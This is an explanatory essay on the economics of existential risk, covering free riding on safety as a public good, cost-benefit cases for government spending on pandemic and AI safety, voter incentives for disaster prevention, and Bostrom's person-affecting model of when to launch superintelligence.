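# Can self-interest be aligned with humanity's long-run survival and flourishing?

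## Why a shared interest in survival does not become a private one

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of the world's people, whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley set the threshold at 5 billion deaths in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The causes usually proposed are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, but the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six.

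Almost everyone would lose from a catastrophe that threatened humanity's survival, yet few people gain by spending their own money or time to prevent one. The question is whether and how ordinary incentives (profit, pay, votes, legal exposure, the wish to stay alive) could be made to favour reducing the danger.

It is reasonable to hope that self-interest can protect humanity's survival, because it does a great deal of good elsewhere. The economist Adam Smith observed that the baker provides our dinner out of self-interest, not kindness. A baker who makes better or cheaper bread earns more and feeds the town better. Humanity's survival is harder to sell than bread, partly because "we all want to survive" can mean three different things.

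### Three levels of interest

A person has an interest in staying alive and doing well, and usually in the same for a few people close to them. The collective interest of everyone now alive is roughly the sum of these individual interests. Humanity has a third interest if we count the generations still to come.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference between a shared interest in humanity's survival and a private one. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. For a person of average luck, the first war adds 99 percentage points to the chance of dying, and the second adds one more. Of the 8 billion people now alive, the first would kill about 7.9 billion and the second another 80 million. For one person and for everyone now alive, nearly all of the loss lies between peace and the first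 war. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much the greater, because it removes everyone who would have lived afterwards. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which uses the thought experiment to show what is special about extinction, estimates that a billion people living on Earth at any one time, for another billion years, would come to at least 10^16 lives.

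Philosophers disagree about whether it counts as a loss if future people never exist. On the total view, which adds up wellbeing no matter whose it is, the loss is enormous. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count for or against a choice. On that view, people who never exist lose nothing, and the interest of humanity is close to the interest of the living.

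The distinction affects what is worth buying. Better vaccines serve all three interests. A sealed refuge would let a small group sit out a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley call such a refuge a pure longtermist good because it does little for people alive today and a lot for the long-run future. A taxpayer who wants to survive gets nothing from the refuge unless she has a place in it.

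### Externalities and public goods

Even the vaccines run into the problem of externalities, which economists understood long before anyone applied the idea to extinction. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, written by an economist who admires markets, starts with the example of a noisy bakery. The noise harms the neighbours but costs the baker nothing, and a baker who pays for soundproofing has to charge more than one who doesn't. But because there are only a few neighbours, they can complain or the baker can offer them free bread, and they can settle the matter among themselves.

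The economist then makes the case harder one step at a time. If the bakery pollutes the air of a whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a city government can measure the smoke and regulate it. If the smoke spreads around the world, no single government has authority over everyone involved. If the harm arrives decades after the profit, politicians have little reason to act while they are in office. And if people cannot agree that the smoke is harmful, they have no basis for bargaining or regulation. The economist puts the existential risk from AI in this last category.

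Safety from catastrophe is a public good, something everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), give the two standard tests for such a good: one party's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can shut anyone out. A stable climate and a low risk of world war pass both. Ocean fish stocks fail the first, a satellite network fails the second because its owner can refuse subscribers, and an oil reserve fails both. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classed the reduction of existential risk as a public good and warned that the market might therefore supply too little of it.

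Existential risk seems to me to be both a commons problem and a public goods problem. In a forum debate, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one commenter objected to the title because a commons, such as a pasture, can be used up, whereas safety is more like a lighthouse, which any number of ships can use but which someone has to be persuaded to build. The reply was that the shared resource is the world's capacity for risky behaviour. If the world can stand only so much danger in total, each laboratory that takes a share of it leaves less for the others. The commons problem calls for limits on risky behaviour, and the public goods problem calls for money for safety.

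### What one contribution buys

Measuring the gap requires a money value for staying alive. Regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. They infer it from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so on average one will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to prevent one death. This figure reflects the value of small changes in risk and does not measure what a particular person is worth.

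Economists estimate the $900 by surveying people, or by observing how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for servicing a nuclear reactor. Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely on the wage evidence and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, so the $10 million used below is somewhat low.

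Governments can also decline to use such figures. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths avoided by its rules on fine particles and ozone, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the agency's reason was that the figures conveyed more certainty than was justified. Deaths from dirty air are far better documented than deaths from a catastrophe that has never occurred, so an official who applied the same reasoning to catastrophes could calculate almost none of the benefit of preventing them.

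Now suppose a programme costing $100 billion would cut the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points for each of 100 million people. Each values that cut at $10,000, which is a thousandth of $10 million. Together they value it at $1 trillion, ten times the programme's cost.

One of these people considers giving $1,000, which would fund a hundred-millionth of the programme. Her gift would be worth $10,000 to everyone together, so it is worthwhile by any public standard, but her own share of the benefit would be a hundredth of a cent. Her personal risk of death would fall by one in a hundred billion.

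| What happens | She pays | She gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives | $0 | $0 |
| She alone gives | $1,000 | $0.0001 |
| Everyone else gives | $0 | $9,999.9999 |
| Everyone gives | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off by almost exactly $1,000 if she keeps her money. If she keeps it while the others pay, she is free riding, which means enjoying a public good without helping to pay for it. If all 100 million reason as she does, nobody pays, and each misses a net gain of $9,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma with very many players. Each does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all would gain if they all cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats clean air the same way, and adds that this is why we pass laws to make people pollute less.

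She has made no mistake here. She believes in the danger, values her life at the going rate and does the sums correctly.

Some concern for strangers would change her answer. If she gave their gains a tenth of the weight she gives her own, the $10,000 spread among them would be worth about $1,000 to her, and she would break even. But a tenth is a lot of weight to give strangers. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist asks students to imagine that news of an earthquake, with 100,000 dead in an unfamiliar country, so distracts them that they cut off the tip of a little finger. The students admit that if their mother asked what was wrong, they would tell her about the finger. This doesn't measure how much they care about strangers, but few people would expect them to name the earthquake instead.

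A government's incentive to pay also depends on how many people it represents. The programme would be worth $100 billion to a government representing 10 million of the 100 million people, which equals the programme's full cost. A government representing more people than that would gain even if it paid for everyone. The economist Mancur Olson called actors in this position a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might provide some AI safety because their own benefit would exceed the cost. Each great power would still prefer that another one paid.

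One participant in the *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* debate objected that survival is worth far more to each person than a shared pasture. A careful herder among careless ones loses out even if he saves the grass, but someone who averts extinction almost alone still gains a great deal. Another participant replied that the gain has to be multiplied by the chance of making the difference. That reply is decisive for the woman with $1,000, but much weaker for the head of an AI company or a nuclear power, whose decisions could change the odds of survival far more than a cheque does.

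### Leigh's five forces

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, set out the most complete recent account of the gap in his May 2026 lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He writes it as an inequality in which the marginal social benefit of mitigation effort is greater than its marginal private benefit. In the example above, a $1,000 gift has a social benefit of $10,000 and a private benefit of a hundredth of a cent.

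He then treats the probability of extinction, p, as a function of two stocks: A, the world's dangerous capability, and D, its capacity for defence. More A raises p and more D lowers it, so mitigation can work through either:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

Screening orders for synthetic DNA holds back A, and faster vaccine production adds to D. Leigh names five forces that keep societies from doing enough of both.

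Leigh starts with people not yet born, who cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Their interests therefore affect policy only through the values of the living. Conventional discounting reduces the weight of those interests further. At 5 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five centuries from now. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013, arguing that a large country captures only a small part of the value of the safety it produces, and that even a world state would capture only the part that goes to people already alive. Future people would gladly pay us to be careful, but they have no way to do so. Leigh acknowledges that the argument needs the total view, or at least some weight on lives that might never begin.

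Free riding between countries does not depend on this premise. Safer laboratories in one country protect all the others, but that country alone pays for them, so each government has reason to wait. This is the same problem as the $1,000 gift, with states as the givers. Since there are fewer states than individuals and each gets a larger share of the benefit, the incentive to do nothing should be weaker for states.

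What Leigh calls an innovation externality is worse than neglect, because it rewards people for adding to the danger. New capabilities bring firms profits and states strategic advantage, while the benefits of defence spill over to rivals. Leigh says we are better at inventing "the rifle than the gun safe". An economy under this pressure would grow more dangerous even if nobody in it cut spending on safety.

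Uncertainty about the risk differs from the other items on the list because it does not by itself create a gap between private and social benefit. Even a world of perfect altruists would struggle to estimate the risk of extinction. The yearly chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, and long records of such fires let insurers set premiums and cities decide how many firefighters to hire. For extinction there are only models and expert judgement, and Leigh worries that the official estimate may be too low, though it may also be too high. A gap appears when interests shape beliefs. A commenter in the forum debate recalled that, while the dangers of smoking were in dispute, smokers and tobacco employees were the people least likely to believe in them. If people who profit from a technology doubt its dangers for the same reason, they will also oppose any penalty for creating those dangers.

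The last force Leigh describes is the politics of prevention. Voters can see a government respond to a pandemic, but they rarely notice one that was prevented. They also have little reason to study remote dangers, since one vote changes so little. As evidence, Leigh points out that many rich countries met COVID-19 without enough protective equipment or testing capacity, despite the warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika. Stockpiling would have been justified even if governments had counted only the interests of living people, because voters themselves were at risk and the danger was familiar. So the fact that future generations can't vote cannot be the main explanation for that failure. Leigh does not say how much of the gap each of his forces accounts for.

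### The disputes that follow

In the worked example, a tax of $1,000 a head would leave everyone $9,000 better off, so even a selfish voter ought to support it. Shulman and Thornley argue that real programmes would also be worth their cost, counting only the benefits to Americans alive today. Much then depends on whether governments can act to protect their citizens' survival, given the politics Leigh describes.

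People alive today may have different interests from humanity as a whole. Those who expect to die within a few decades anyway might accept a gamble, for longer or richer lives, that would be reckless on behalf of everyone who could come later. Competition might also work against the interests of both present and future people, if a company or state that slows down merely gives the lead to a rival. Some economists and lawyers would align private interests with the shared one by using liability, insurance, prizes or pay to penalize risk and reward reducing it. These measures are hard to apply to the worst outcomes, which would leave no court to award damages and nobody to collect them.

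## The case that self-interest, pursued through government, already supports far more safety

A government can make everyone pay at once, which the woman with $1,000 could not do. Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States could use this power now to buy much more safety, at a price that would suit even selfish taxpayers. They give future generations no weight in this argument and use the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

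### The calculation

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 per cent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, which leaves a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe in the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is 1.85 per cent a decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so the paper gives each American a 5-in-9 chance of dying if one happens. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, the average American's risk is about 1 per cent over the decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

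Most of the package they propose is for protection against pandemics, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause trouble, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor rivers and sewage for genetic traces of new pathogens. Ten years of the pandemic spending that the Biden administration proposed would cost $176 billion, and the observatory $122 billion. They also allow up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk and for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, but they use $400 billion to be cautious.

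They then suppose that all this would cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved, among 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
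| Part of that going to Americans already alive (80 per cent) | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | $400 billion |

That is about $1,200 per person for a benefit worth nearly $2,000. Several of their assumptions make the package look less worthwhile. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, and 7 per cent was the highest discount rate in the federal guidance they cite. They also assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that all the benefit arrives at the end.

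### What the result depends on

Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate. With these inputs, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The larger cut in risk multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher value of life by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

The cut in risk is also the input with the least evidence. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds, all consistent with what we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. They call this a low bar, and it probably is if the danger is as great as Ord thinks, because the package would only have to remove about a twentieth of it. The package would cover its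 cost by removing even less, about 0.06 points.

The 17 per cent, which appears nowhere in the table, matters because it makes the cut believable. Someone who puts the decade's risk at a tenth of their figure would need the package to remove a third of the danger before it paid for itself. Their figure may be too high, because the 5 per cent for nuclear war counts every full-scale war as killing 5 billion people, although Shulman himself thinks mass famine is less likely than the estimate they cite. But they also spread the AI risk evenly over a century, which makes it too low for anyone who expects human-level AI within a few years.

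A stricter standard of value would also change the answer. Health economists often price a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, the benefit is $412 billion and the package barely passes. At $50,000, a threshold American researchers still cite, the benefit halves and the package fails, unless it cuts the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s and that updating it for inflation and economic growth would more than double it.

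Justifying the pandemic measures, which account for nearly $300 billion of the $320 billion, does not require forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 per cent. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. The benefit barely exceeds the cost, but the $16 trillion estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, and the actual number passed 1.2 million.

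AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk but about 3 per cent of the cost. The case for funding AI safety rests on that low cost. On the inputs in the table, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe this decade.

### Jones's model of the best level of spending

A package can pass a cost-benefit test and still be much too small or badly chosen. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones assumes that AI is coming and looks for the best amount to spend on making it safer. He had earlier modelled how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

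He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000).

In the model, one representative person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If they survive, the rest of life is worth V. The person chooses x to maximize

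u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β is a discount for having to wait. At the best level of spending, the last dollar of consumption given up costs as much satisfaction as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones rearranges that condition to get a formula for s, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

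Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life divided by a year's consumption. Jones uses numbers he considers cautious. He assumes that 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent, that the risk is 1 per cent, and that a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent of GDP.

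The full version needs an assumption about how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In the baseline, the risk without spending (δ₀) is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most a fraction φ = 0.5 of it, and α is set so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the best level of spending to 8.3 per cent of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9 per cent.

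Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. The best share is zero when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, assuming a risk of only 0.1 per cent, or spending that is a fifth as effective, is enough to bring it to zero.

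The large figures are hard to square with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. It would cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to have mixed his units, because he measures the value of life in years of consumption but compares it with ten years' consumption as if that were one year's. Correcting for this would lower the rough estimate of 1.8 per cent to about 0.2, and would make zero the best level of spending in the baseline. A simple check supports this, since spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 a head, cuts the risk by a quarter of a point, which is worth $25,000. These numbers come from the draft of March 2025. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of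 the cases he considers.

Despite this problem, the $100,000 figure still holds as a ceiling. It is what people should be willing to pay to remove a 1 per cent risk completely, and spread over twenty years it comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. How much of it is worth spending depends on the price of safety, and the two calculations give very different prices. The $400 billion package is about 1.4 per cent of one year's American GDP, and Shulman and Thornley expect it to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline curve, the same money would cut the risk from AI by about 0.005 percentage points.

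Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. The optimistic figure is more plausible for the first few billion dollars than for later spending, because the cheapest precautions come first and governments have bought few of them. Shulman and Thornley, relying on an estimate for 2020, put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to spend much more than that, but the case for spending a tenth of GDP depends on how much such large sums would reduce the risk, which nobody has observed.

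### Whether wealth will close the gap

Societies may buy more safety as they get richer, without anyone having to persuade them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, compare this to the Kuznets curve in environmental economics, where pollution rises as a poor country industrializes and falls once its people are rich enough to care about clean air. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain that wealth makes extra consumption matter less and the future more valuable. With the satisfaction curve that Jones uses, giving up a dollar for safety hurts a quarter as much when a person's consumption doubles.

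They also argue that halting growth is risky. If a dangerous technology already exists, each year at the present level of development is another year of exposure to it. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while but still lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because protective technologies and the wealth to pay for them would arrive sooner.

All of this describes what a "planner" would choose. In a forum discussion of an older version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader cited Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy as "a global collective utility-maximizing decision". Jones's model has the same limitation, because one representative person decides for everybody and nobody can free ride. As people get richer, they would be willing to pay more for safety if they could buy it together, but greater wealth doesn't make them coordinate.

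### Where self-interest stops

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that making humanity's long-run future go well should be a priority, but they advise longtermists not to ask governments to act on its stronger forms. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice by the living is worth a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects. Its very cautious regulation would delay cures for diseases. Most people care about future generations to some degree, but not enough to accept these sacrifices, and a democratic government that imposed them would lose public support.

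They think asking for less would lose little. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and the observatory, already pass the ordinary test, and each new measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research practices that halve the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point. If the observatory has already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, the same practices would remove only a quarter of a point. The claim that a policy for the living would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" is a judgement about how quickly these returns fall.

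Refuges are the main exception, because they would save so few of the people taxed to build them. Shulman and Thornley would have the government fund refuges according to citizens' "altruistic willingness to pay", the amount they would give up to honour their moral commitments. There are precedents for counting this amount. When the US Department of Justice judged a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to let in those who do. If Americans would each give $5 a year for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

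The $5 is hypothetical, but people's views on extinction seem open to change. In one survey, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, which is roughly Parfit's comparison. When the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, the figure rose to 50 per cent. Money raised this way does support survival, but it comes from conscience rather than self-interest.

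Altruism also plays a part in the package that pays for itself. Shulman and Thornley concede that "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest", for the same reason that the woman kept her $1,000. They hope that people who care about others, including longtermists, will campaign until the public notices, so that selfish voters would only have to agree.

### Whether voters reward prevention

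The best-known evidence comes from floods and storms. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal disaster spending to the presidential vote in about 3,100 American counties at the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and estimated how a county's vote for the president's party changed when spending there changed. The estimates control for the county's usual leanings, the national swing, the party's previous result and the damage from disasters.

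Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per additional vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero.

Yet preparedness was a very good buy. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced later damage by about 0.1 per cent, and because the damage was so much larger than the preparedness budget, each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 after allowing for interest and wear. The $7 estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about $1.60 to $13, and the next project may return less than the average one did. But even the low end of that range is more than the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004 the federal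 government nevertheless spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3 billion on relief.

Short memories do not explain the pattern well, since relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. This fits the public goods problem, because a cheque benefits one household while a levee protects the whole town. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether preparedness grants to individuals, for example to strengthen their houses, would have won more votes.

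Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election returns cannot reveal what voters want. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether disaster prevention or relief should come first. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent and relief of 20 per cent, and clear majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters and people who distrust the government. They also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. More spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as more spending on relief.

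State ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention offer a check on whether people vote the way they answer surveys. Voters approved nine of the eleven that legislatures had put on general-election ballots since 1990, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of measures on all subjects referred in the same way. With only eleven measures, one more defeat would have put the approval rate for prevention slightly below the average. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the public cares only about relief.

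The two sets of findings are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. In the survey, the researchers told people what the governor had done. In a real county, relief follows a disaster that was on the news, but a new culvert gets no coverage. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, state legislators typically believe that people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

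Distrust of officials is another possible explanation. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) try to explain why democracies struggle to pay now for protection later. Gilens and colleagues group this paper with studies in which voters suspect that officials will waste or steal the money, but Gilens and colleagues' own respondents did not find corruption an especially persuasive reason to prefer relief.

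Politicians need actual votes, so Healy and Malhotra come closer to measuring the incentive. But if ignorance is the obstacle, publicity could remove it more easily than anyone could change what voters want. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, provides a hint of this. It gave 57 communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in their counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain this.

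Short now advises officials to spend more on prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says officials who expect voters to punish them for it are wrong. The same article mentions recent cuts in federal funding for both relief and prevention.

### Pandemic budgets after COVID-19

Floods happen often enough for voters to learn from them, but a global catastrophe would have no precedent. COVID-19 is the closest thing to a test of whether a very large disaster changes what governments spend money on. It killed Americans in every state, and the spending that might prevent another pandemic was small compared with the losses.

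The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019. The Biden administration later asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness. Shulman and Thornley double that figure to get the largest item in their package. The PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 contained about $2 billion of new spending. The Build Back Better bill originally included $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention, but this was dropped when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act. Shulman and Thornley write that by 2025, funding to prevent future pandemics had "not increased much" since 2019.

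Public opinion does not explain this. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, most people in even the most sceptical groups thought the government had spent too little on pandemic preparations before COVID-19. But when the researchers repeated their general questions in 2023, support for more spending on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice the fall in support for relief spending. A politician who wanted to protect the public from the next pandemic had majority support, but those voters were unlikely to punish her for waiting.

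## The case that living people's interests favour taking large risks

The calculations for taxpayers compared a catastrophe with carrying on as usual, in which everyone now alive still eventually dies. If a dangerous technology might cure ageing, people who care only about those already living may have good reason to want it soon, even at a risk that would be reckless if later generations counted too.

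Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that living people's interests can favour taking large risks to develop AI that far exceeds human abilities. His earlier work on extinction counted 10^16 possible future lives. Here he adopts the person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to surgery for a heart condition that would otherwise be fatal. The patient is far more likely to die during the operation than on any ordinary day, but without surgery the daily risk adds up.

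### The life-expectancy calculation

In the simplest version, the choice is between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom supposes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

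(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This condition holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the risk would have to be below about 33 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, that limit would rise to about 67 per cent.

These ceilings treat a year of life in the distant future as equal to next year. Many people don't value time that way, and Bostrom's later models include a discount rate. In those models a life with yearly death risk m, discounted at rate ρ, is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. At 3 per cent, the ordinary life is worth 18 discounted years and the very long one only 33. Applying his formula to the choice between now and never gives these ceilings:

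| Yearly discount rate | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 33% | 7% |

The 3 and 5 per cent are Bostrom's medium and high rates. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) reports the 33 per cent as an average from experiments in which people chose between sooner and later rewards. That rate is probably too high for decisions about survival, and rates in models of the whole economy are nearer 5 per cent. Still, modest impatience cuts the acceptable risk to less than half of what it is in the simple model.

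### When to launch

Waiting might make the launch safer. In Bostrom's timing model, safety work cuts the chance of failure by a fixed fraction each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Expected years of life, if the launch comes after t years, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life people get while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Here p₀ is the starting risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after (1/40 and 1/1,400). The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

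(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If it is already lower than that, the best moment is now. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the table, the best delay is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. It is also short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months.

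Discounting lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of distant benefits but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. A 3 per cent discount rate extends those eight months to about two years and eight months. A better life after the launch shortens the wait. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the 3 per cent discount rate extends the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, but doubling the quality of later life shortens it to 6.7. If later life is good enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

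Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Until a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the safety work. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for some weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and then more slowly. On these assumptions, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, developers also run safety tests, launching sooner after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures.

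The burst of progress is plausible, but Bostrom assumes its size rather than estimating it from data. The advice to hurry through the earlier stage depends on this burst. If researchers can do most of the important work on weaker systems, there is less reason to hurry past them.

He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. Nobody controls the timing as he assumes in his models, and he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

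### The young and the old

The best delay for the average person is not the best delay for everyone. Suppose the risk at launch is p and a person's yearly risk of death is m. Launching now gives her a 1 − p chance of the long life. If she waits a year, she may die first, which costs her about m × (1 − p) of that chance. Ignoring the value of the waiting year itself, delay pays only while safety work cuts the risk by more than this amount each year. At a 20 per cent risk, the thresholds are:

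| Person | Yearly risk of death | Cut in AI risk needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0.06 points a year |
| Average person in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | 2 points a year |
| Someone very old or ill | 10% | 8 points a year |

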